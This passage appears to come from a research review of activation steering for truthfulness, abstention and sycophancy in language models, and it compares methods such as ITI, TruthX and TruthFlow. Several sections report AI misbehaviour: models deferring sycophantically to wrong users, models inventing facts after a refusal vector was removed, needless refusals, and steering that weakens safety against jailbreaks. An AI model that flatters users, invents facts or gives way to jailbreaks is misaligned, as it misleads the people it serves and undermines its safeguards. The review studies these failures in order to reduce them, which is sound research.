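| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

ITI lost 11 to 13 points on FACTOR. A likely cause is that ITI distorts the probabilities of ordinary text, as it did when it raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy. Evasive answers can't explain the loss, because the model only had to rank fixed continuations.

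TruthX avoided this damage but brought little benefit outside TruthfulQA. It gained almost 20 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, but only 4.7 on Natural Questions and at most 1.2 on the other four tests. Most of what it learned seems specific to TruthfulQA.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ITI, because Zhang and colleagues relied on publicly released models and outputs, and at least some released ITI models aren't quite equivalent to the original method. They also list scores of 36.10 for fine-tuning and 33.40 for Contrast-Consistent Search under Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues had published the same figures for LLaMA-7B, so these two results probably come from the older model.

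### Truth Forest: several directions in each head

ITI uses one direction in each head, although truthfulness may span several dimensions. Truth Forest, a 2024 method, trains several probes on each head and requires their directions to be at right angles, so that each probe captures a different feature of truthfulness. It then combines the directions in a weighted sum.

A sum of fixed vectors is still one fixed vector, so the push to each head is the same for every question. Any advantage over ITI must come from a better estimate of that vector or a better choice of heads. Truth Forest still raised True*Info from 29.6 to 63.2 in its original test on LLaMA-7B. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it scored 22 points higher than ITI but produced many evasive answers.

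### TruthFlow: a correction for each question

In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) questioned whether one vector could suit every question. For each question, they calculated the difference between the hidden states of true and false answers at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Many of these differences pointed in roughly the same direction, but others did not. Some of this variation probably reflects wording.

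TruthFlow trains a second network to predict the right correction from the question. For each training question, let h be the activation at the question's last token and d the difference between the average activations over the true and false answers. The network learns to travel from h to d by flow matching, a technique that also underlies some image generators. A point on the straight line between them is

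z_t = (1 − t)h + td, with t running from 0 to 1,

and the velocity along the line is always d − h. With h = (2, 1) and d = (0, 3), for example, the velocity is (−2, 2) and the halfway point is (1, 2). The network learns to predict the velocity from t and z_t. For a new question d is unknown, so TruthFlow starts from h and follows the predicted velocities until t = 1, where it arrives at an estimate of d.

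The estimate is noisy, so TruthFlow applies singular value decomposition to the training differences to find the directions that account for most of their size. It keeps only the part of the estimate that lies along the top directions, and 10 to 20 of these are enough on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TruthFlow then multiplies the filtered estimate by α and adds it at every token in one middle layer.

Wang and colleagues trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions, tested on the other 409, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. These are the True*Info scores:

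| Model | Unedited | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.56 | 43.11 | 54.91 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.79 | 47.43 | 54.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.97 | 49.32 | 61.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74.39 | 71.07 | 76.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69.99 | 64.34 | 74.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.33 | 61.46 | 73.35 |

TruthFlow improved all six models, by between 1 and 15 points, while ITI made four of them worse. However, it isn't clear whether TruthFlow's gains come from tailoring the correction to each question. Without the filtering step, which uses the same directions for every question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18, almost the same as the unedited model. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the unfiltered correction gained 6 points and filtering added another 9. The ablation doesn't include a single shared vector added at the same layer, which would have been a useful comparison.

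The gains hardly transferred to other datasets. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an editor trained on all of TruthfulQA raised True*Info by about 1 point on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while ITI lowered it by 12 points on Natural Questions and 9 on TriviaQA. ITI had earlier improved LLaMA-7B's results on both datasets, but in those tests the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own.

### Choosing the heads for each question as well

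Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, vary both the direction and the heads. Their method, QRAE, scores how well a head separates the true and false answers to a question:

s = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (σ⁺ + σ⁻ + ε).

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the head's average activations on the true and false answers, σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the variances within each group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered. A small network learns to predict this score from the question's activations, and QRAE edits the 48 heads with the highest predictions. A second network starts from each head's difference of means and adjusts it to the question. It is trained to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and of the best answer relative to other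 true ones.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, QRAE raised True*Info from 62.0 to 85.1 and MC1 from 39.1% to 63.3%. Choosing the heads for each question raised True*Info to only 74.2, while adjusting the vectors without this choice raised it to 83.3, so most of the gain comes from the second network. This network is trained on TruthfulQA's own ranking of answers, so QRAE resembles fine-tuning on the benchmark, though the language model's weights stay fixed. After training on TruthfulQA, MC1 rose by 24.2 points on that benchmark but by 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. The gains on these last two datasets are larger than TruthX's, though the two methods were tested on different models.

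*Steering When Necessary* argues that ITI's fixed strength can spoil answers that were already right. Its method uses the answer as the model writes it to decide when to steer, partly because the question alone often doesn't reveal whether the answer will go wrong.

### Do the gains hold up in other researchers' tests?

Scores from different papers can't be compared directly because the papers use different models as judges. Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuned GPT-3 models. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) used GPT-3.5, and *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) used fine-tuned Llama-2 models. Unedited Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 38.70 on True*Info in the TruthX experiments and 74.39 in the TruthFlow experiments.

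Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured how much the score depends on which model judges the answers. The score was the share of answers judged both truthful and informative. The same 817 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 50.6% with Qwen-235B and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Changing the judge can also reverse a result. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer raised the score by 3.1 points with the Llama judge but lowered it by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra.

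Comparing changes within each study is safer. The table gives the change in points on TruthfulQA, using True*Info except in Sun's column. "Llama-2" means Llama-2-7B-Chat and "Llama-3" means Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2 | Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 | Wang and colleagues, Llama-3 | Liao and colleagues, Llama-3 | Sun, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | +1 | −1 | +1 | +7 | −2 |
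| Truth Forest | +23 | – | – | +11 | – |
| TruthX | +34 | +5 | – | +3 | – |
| TruthFlow | – | +10 | +13 | – | – |
| QRAE | – | – | – | +23 | – |

Each new method did best in its own developers' tests. TruthX gained 34 points in its developers' tests but only 5 and 3 points in tests by others. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it did worse than ITI, the method it was meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues also found that TruthX lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 32.03% to 31.54%, whereas its developers had reported a rise of almost 20 points.

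Some of this gap may come from the setup. An editing strength suited to written answers could fail on multiple choice, and a different judge could shrink the gain on written answers. ICTNLP released editors for 13 models, but not for Llama-3, and released no training code, so Liao and colleagues presumably had to build their own version. Wang and colleagues said they tested TruthX on only one model because of a lack of released editors, but ICTNLP lists editors for two of the other models in their study, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

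Sun's study is the only one in the table that wasn't promoting a new steering method, but its evidence on ITI is weak. It used a reimplementation, 100 questions and strengths of up to 5, compared with 15 in the original. The 2-point loss it found is also within the noise, since the unedited model scored between 58% and 61% in three runs. Still, the result fits with the small or negative effects Wang and colleagues found on most of their models, and with ITI's failures on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models reported in *REAL*.

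Training on TruthfulQA may also inflate the gains. Sun tested a small add-on network that adjusts the model's output scores. It gained 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with 27% of the test questions, and lost 2.0 when trained on a different dataset. However, the two runs also differed in other details, and a simpler version of the network showed no benefit from overlap. The methods above avoid direct overlap by splitting TruthfulQA in half, but both halves share a style of question and answer.

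Other recent methods have produced gains on newer models. *LinEAS* (2025), which learns its edits to several layers at once, raised MC1 by up to almost 5 points on two Qwen models and Gemma-2-2B with 1,024 training examples. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* uses control theory to calculate the edits. It improved Llama-3-8B's True*Info by about 17% and kept over 96% of answers informative.

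Truth Forest has the strongest independent support, as two rival groups measured gains of 23 and 11 points in their comparisons. Independent results for TruthX suggest a gain of 3 to 5 points. The developers of TruthFlow and QRAE reported larger gains for their own methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Liao and colleagues didn't include TruthFlow in their comparison, so the two methods haven't been tested directly against each other.

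## Does steering for truthfulness also stop hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues presented TruthX as a remedy for hallucination, but its large gains came on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Hallucination takes other forms too, and steering that reduces one form can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Four different failures

| Failure | Example of a wrong answer | Better answer |
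|---|---|---|
| Repeating a misconception | Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | The mirror breaks |
| Inventing a fact | Emily Lacey plays Susie Trenton in *When We First Met* | I don't know of that character |
| Contradicting a supplied text | Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball title, when the passage names Duke | Duke, according to the passage |
| Answering when it should abstain | cot(−540°) = 0 | The value is undefined |

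The first example is from TruthfulQA. The second is from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, in which Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) asked Qwen3-4B a question it lacked the knowledge to answer. At first the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall any Susie Trenton. After the researchers subtracted a vector for refusing harmful requests, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

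A vector learned from TruthfulQA captures the difference between accurate answers and popular false ones. "Emily Lacey" is not a popular belief. Adding a vector also supplies no new facts, so steering can at most push the model toward admitting ignorance here. Siu and colleagues got only weak results when they steered directly against extrinsic hallucination.

In the basketball example, a truthfulness vector could do harm. Arkansas really did win in 1994, so steering toward the truth would move the model away from the passage. The cotangent question has no true answer to steer toward, so the model has to reject the question.

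The categories overlap, since a model that invents an actress should also have abstained. But a model that knew more about films could have answered correctly, whereas no model could give a value for cot(−540°), because it is undefined.

### TruthfulQA as a measure of hallucination

The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are well supported in the training data, so repeating them doesn't count as extrinsic hallucination. A model with a perfect score could still invent court cases or biographies. The questions also come without passages, so the test can't measure whether a model contradicts a text it was given.

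Lin and colleagues designed the test to measure imitative falsehoods, so this objection applies to how later researchers used it. In 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin released a new multiple-choice version with different answer options but the same focus on misconceptions.

A more serious problem for steering is that the direction learned from TruthfulQA may be specific to TruthfulQA. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on LLaMA2-7B-Chat's activations for TruthfulQA answers. It classified 82% of held-out answers correctly, but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A direction computed as a difference of means, as in ITI, fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct worked better on the other datasets, at 63%.

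A direction that barely separates true from false statements on other datasets is an unpromising way to make a model's answers on those datasets more truthful. This may explain why TruthX and TruthFlow gained so little outside TruthfulQA. But classification and steering are different tasks, and ITI did bring LLaMA-7B modest gains on two trivia datasets.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Better-chosen training data might yield a direction that works everywhere. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), looked for one in the LLaMA-2 models. They used short statements that the models could easily judge, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", instead of misleading questions.

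The directions from false to true were often similar for different kinds of statement, but not always. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were roughly opposite, though they were aligned in LLaMA-2-70B. In one layer of the 13B model, the directions for statements about the locations of cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. "Beijing is in China" is true and joins two closely associated names. "Beijing is not in China" joins the same names but is false. A small example shows how this could produce a right angle. Let the first number in each activation stand for truth and the second for association:

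| Statements | True | False | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Both together | average (1, 0) | average (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The first two differences are at right angles because their dot product, 2 × 2 + 2 × (−2), is 0. They mix truth with association in opposite ways, so combining the data cancels the association and leaves only truth.

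Marks and Tegmark tested this remedy by steering. They computed a difference-of-means vector from plain and negated statements about cities, then added it while LLaMA-2-13B judged false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently as true ones. Subtracting the vector while the model judged true statements scored 0.97. A direction learned from geography therefore strongly affected judgements about vocabulary.

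These experiments covered simple statements, not question answering. Marks and Tegmark also couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because their true statements were also commonly believed. TruthfulQA consists of questions whose commonly believed answers are false, so steering along a direction for common belief would make a model's answers worse.

Liu and colleagues trained probes on a much wider mix of data, 41 datasets from 14 types of task, and tested them on eight datasets from three other types. The difference-of-means probe averaged 70% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 74% on LLaMA2-13B-Chat and 77% on Mistral-7B. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

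Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single flat boundary in activation space with true answers on one side and false ones on the other, but the averages support a weaker conclusion. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, accuracy was 83% on science questions but only 59% on Natural Questions, which asks for specific facts of the kind models often invent. The probe also combined activations from many attention heads. Liu and colleagues left steering with it to future work, so these results don't establish that such steering would reduce hallucination.

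### When factuality and faithfulness conflict

Researchers often call agreement with the world factuality, and agreement with a supplied text or instruction faithfulness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, measured how methods aimed at one affect the other. They used True*Info for factuality. For faithfulness they used questions about how the events in a passage relate to one another, based on a collection of annotated news text called PDTB. These are the scores for LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

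| Method | True*Info | PDTB score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6 | 17.4 |
| ITI | 59.9 | 14.8 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 5.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| SPACE | 67.1 | 26.1 |

TruthX gained 6 points on True*Info and lost two-thirds of the PDTB score. Context-aware decoding, which favours words that the passage makes more likely, had the opposite effect. The PDTB score is the product of three parts, and nearly all of TruthX's loss came from one, accuracy on counterfactual questions, which fell from 27% to 10%. These questions are a narrow test of reading comprehension, so we can't tell from them how often TruthX would make a model contradict a document.

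Raising the True*Info score doesn't always lower the PDTB score. ITI slightly improved both on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but on Qwen2-7B-Instruct it raised True*Info by 1.4 points and cut the PDTB score from 26.5 to 17.3.

The paper's method, SPACE, edits only attention heads whose probes do well on both tasks, and builds each vector from both kinds of data. It scored best on both tests for all three main models. The theoretical argument for it is much weaker than these results. The paper's proof that factuality and faithfulness must share a region of activation space assumes that any mixture of a factual point and a faithful point is already in both regions. That assumption directly implies a shared region, so the proof adds no evidence that one exists.

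### Steering a model to follow a supplied text

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered for faithfulness directly. Each question came with a passage that researchers had altered to contradict what a model probably remembers, such as the one naming Duke as the 1994 champion. The question and altered passage are followed by the passage's answer in examples with the trait, and by the original answer in examples without it. To protect the model's ability to answer from memory, Goyal and Daumé also added questions without passages, followed by their original answers, to the examples with the trait.

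They then checked for side effects using three kinds of specificity, which is the extent to which steering changes only its target:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, survive.
- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour survives under ordinary conditions. Here, the model should still answer from memory when there is no passage.
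- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under harder conditions. Here, Goyal and Daumé added a distracting passage, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996, to the question about 1994.

The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the desired answer, before and after difference-of-means steering. The desired answer is Duke with the altered passage and Arkansas in the other two cases.

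| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering raised faithfulness by 0.17 and hardly affected answers from memory, but it lowered the score on questions with a distracting passage by 0.21. After steering, the other three models almost never answered correctly when the passage was distracting. Goyal and Daumé also tried four other steering methods, and every method lowered the distracting-passage score on every model, by 0.10 to 0.25.

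The vector seems to have increased reliance on whatever text is present, whether or not it answers the question. None of the training examples contained an irrelevant passage, so nothing in them distinguished using relevant text from using any text. However, the score counts only matches with the original answer, so some of the new errors may not have been copied from the distracting passage.

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-of-means steering raised compliance with such requests from 0.84 to 0.92, while safety on openly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Most of the damage showed up only in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In those tests, safety fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Jailbreaks move the activations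 for a harmful request toward those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also encourages compliance with jailbroken harmful ones.

### Steering toward "I don't know"

A model should abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer or when a question has no answer. Itai and colleagues built steering vectors for abstention from pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which asks about a book that doesn't exist. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and took a difference of means from 64 pairs of each kind.

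Adding these vectors in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more on ambiguous questions and questions about things that don't exist, but also on questions it could answer. Random vectors had no clear effect on abstention.

The three vectors overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, yet subtracting the harmful-request vector led Qwen3-4B to invent Emily Lacey. An operator who subtracts it to reduce needless refusals might therefore get more invented facts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar overlap when vectors are added. Adding a vector for either knowledge-based or safety-based refusal generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept, with the largest effect in Llama models.

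Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the size of this trade-off across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". They identified the attention heads and feed-forward networks that affect the gap between these two scores, and multiplied the outputs of those that favour abstention. This method is related to steering, but it amplifies what a component already produces instead of adding a fixed vector.

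At moderate amplification, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%), but they also abstained on more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). On a test with equal numbers of both, the total error rate would barely change, from 30.8% to 30.6%, so the intervention mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. That may be worthwhile in medicine, where a confident error can do more harm than a missing answer.

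Even extreme amplification didn't eliminate the unsupported answers. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

Models may also detect that a question is impossible and still answer it. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a direction that separated valid from impossible mathematics and coding questions in 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the model had written anything, an impossible question scored higher along this direction than a valid one about 94% of the time. The direction was almost at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests, so training a model to refuse those may do little to make it reject impossible questions, such as one asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined.

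Adding the impossibility direction to Mistral-7B-Instruct made the model treat valid mathematics questions as invalid 33 percentage points more often than adding a random vector did. Subtracting it made the model correctly object to impossible questions 38 points less often. Adding the vector had a smaller effect, 4 to 24 points across four models, on questions whose supplied passage lacks the answer. Models should abstain on both kinds of question, but steering that works for one won't necessarily work for the other.

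The trade-off between invention and needless refusal also exists without steering. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites results from the HalluLens benchmark. In one task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but it refused 57% of the questions that had answers. Developers can also adjust the balance in training by rewarding "I don't know", as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does.

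Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they trained a small classifier on the same components' contributions to decide whether to answer each question or abstain. Compared with the unmodified models, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, and needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier could treat answerable and unanswerable questions differently, whereas amplification had made the models more likely to abstain on both.

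## Can sycophancy be suppressed without suppressing agreement in general?

An assistant should contradict a user who is wrong and agree with one who is right. Researchers usually build sycophancy vectors by comparing agreement with disagreement, so subtracting one may make the model less willing to agree with either user. An intervention that makes a model abstain more on every question has a similar problem, because it doesn't teach the model when to abstain.

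### The first sycophancy vectors

In summer 2023, the forum post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* described a sycophancy vector for Llama-2-7B, a base model with no training as an assistant. The data came from Anthropic. In each item, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks whether the model agrees. The vector was the difference between the layer 29 activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, averaged over 5,000 items.

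Although these were matters of opinion with no correct answers, subtracting the vector improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, and adding it made them worse. When asked what happens if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hits you, the model with the vector added answered that you would be killed, while the model with it subtracted answered that you would be fine. The post cites the TruthfulQA results as evidence that agreeing with users' opinions and repeating misconceptions partly share a cause.

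Readers suggested other explanations. Many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literal one, so an unrelated vector such as "love" minus "hate" might also move a model between them. One reader also suspected that the sycophancy vector changed how much the model relied on earlier parts of the prompt. In some of the published answers, the model with the vector subtracted also failed to agree with reasonable views. When an environmental scientist asked about investing more in renewable energy, it favoured "whatever will help us to live a better life".

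A follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, extended the method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. In December 2023, Rimsky and colleagues published a more systematic version, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They ran the model twice on each multiple-choice question, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the other letter, and averaged the differences in activations at that letter to get a steering vector. When a user proposed eating only dessert, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea if the vector was added to its activations and recommended a balanced diet if the vector was subtracted.

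Steering had a small measured effect on sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. Both adding and subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy slightly. By comparison, the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to let developers change the model, moved the corrigibility score from 0.45 to 0.83.

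### Why a vector for agreement is imprecise

A model with two numbers per activation can illustrate the problem. Let the first number represent agreement and the second represent deference, meaning agreement given only to please the user:

| Reply | Activation | After subtracting (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user who is wrong | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Disagrees with a user who is wrong | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) |
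| Agrees with a user who is right | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |

The difference between the first two replies is (2, 2), which includes both agreement and deference. Subtracting half of it lowers agreement by 1 in every row, including the last, where the agreement was justified. The difference between the first and third replies is (0, 2), so using it would change only deference. That comparison needs examples of users who are right, which opinion questions can't provide.

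The examples used to build a vector also affect how well it works. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three vectors for capitulation, or giving in when a user challenges an answer. The most effective vector came from replies that voiced agreement or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake," and it also produced the most coherent text. This is consistent with sycophancy vectors working partly through general agreement, but the added phrases may simply have made the capitulation clearer.

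*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes an overcorrection it calls forced contrarianism. A model steered against sycophancy avoided a plain "yes" even to an elementary mathematical truth, and instead said awkwardly that it couldn't disagree.

### The dual-stance test

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) measures this side effect by having users argue both sides of each topic in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably deferring to the user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which a one-sided test would count as sycophancy. But it usually rejected the reverse claim, so it seemed to have a stable preference.

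The test covered 25 topics, including six with a clear scientific answer, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. The model was prompted to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to begin its reply with "yes" or "no". On seven topics, including tea and coffee, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Buchan computed the difference between the mean activations for disagreement and agreement at layer 8, using the last token before the reply, and added it during generation.

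Steering against sycophancy sharply reduced agreement on sycophantic topics, but it also somewhat reduced agreement with correct factual statements. Agreement fell by 88.9% from an initial 93.2% on the sycophantic topics, and by 14.3% from an initial 95.7% on the correct statements. The steered model was less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that the Moon landings happened. A test using only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The vector was therefore not specific to sycophancy, though it did not lower all agreement equally either.

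Buchan could predict how strongly steering would affect a topic from the lower of its two agreement rates. This rate correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88 across the original topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. Steering may therefore mostly overturn answers the model is only weakly committed to.

The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement also differed. Buchan found the main directions of variation within each group and measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was about 0.15, compared with 0.32 when the replies were split at random. The activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector, which was built from all agreement, lay almost equally along both sets.

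Changing the prompt removed most of the sycophancy without any steering. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% with the "friend" prompt to 5% with a neutral one and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Steering with the vector at half the main strength lowered agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3 points under the "friend" prompt. An operator who steers on every prompt could therefore lose more correct agreement on prompts that already produce little sycophancy.

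These results come from only a few factual topics and one 8-billion-parameter model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects. Evidence on CAA is mixed. The conference abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that CAA reduces accuracy when the user is correct, while vectors for roles such as Skeptic do not. However, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found no factual errors with either method on a set of 16 facts.

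### Sycophancy as several behaviours

If a model represents justified and sycophantic agreement differently, better-chosen examples might separate them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, such as 18 − 12. They counted repeating a user's claim that the answer is 5 as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a claim that it is 6 as genuine agreement. They also studied exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means between replies that showed it and all other replies, so the negative examples for sycophantic agreement included genuine agreement.

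In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The model seems to represent agreement in general first, and only later whether the agreement is justified. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. But the sycophantic replies in these data are also false, so their direction may partly represent falsehood.

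Steering also appeared to separate the behaviours. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers of Qwen3-30B, while no other behaviour changed by more than about 1 point. The corresponding figures were 10.4 and 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B, and 7.1 and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

But this test couldn't detect an increase in genuine agreement, because the model already agreed with every correct claim before steering. A vector that raised all agreement would have produced the same result. The unsteered model also agreed with almost no false claims, so when Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the vector for genuine agreement, the test could hardly have detected a drop in sycophantic agreement.

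A harder test based on TruthfulQA provides better evidence. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in only 6.2%, so steering had room to increase both. The sycophancy vector affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. In longer conversations, adding this vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The vectors seem partly separable, but these experiments mostly made models more sycophantic, so they don't establish that subtracting the same vectors would leave justified agreement intact.

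Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, further divided sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it stays neutral at first, then adopts the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic example scores higher than a non-sycophantic one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

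| Result | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual / opinion examples | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion / factual examples | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma represents factual and opinion sycophancy in nearly the same direction, while Llama uses quite different directions. The effects of steering were consistent with this. On Gemma, either vector could change the rate of either kind of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points. On Llama, the matching vector changed the rate by 22 points for factual sycophancy and 59 for opinion sycophancy, while the other vector changed it by only 11 and 19. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one combined vector, the lowest rates they achieved without too many unclear replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for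 opinion sycophancy. Using the two vectors at separate strengths lowered these to 9% and 7%.

### Steering selected attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, intervened on individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. They studied cases where a model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They selected heads and shifted their activations as in Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), but used the probes' weights as the steering directions.

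| Share of correct answers abandoned (%) | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction in feed-forward network | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the selected heads worked best for both models, although a probe on Gemma's residual stream had classified 99.6% of examples correctly. Llama improved substantially, though random directions also helped somewhat, and the result for Gemma is weaker. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, so Gemma would have abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 afterwards.

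In this small test, head-level steering reduced harmful reversals with little or no loss of useful ones, in which a model corrects a wrong answer after the user doubts it. The reported accuracies imply that Gemma corrected about 24% of its wrong answers before steering and 39% after, while Llama corrected about 25% before and 22% after.

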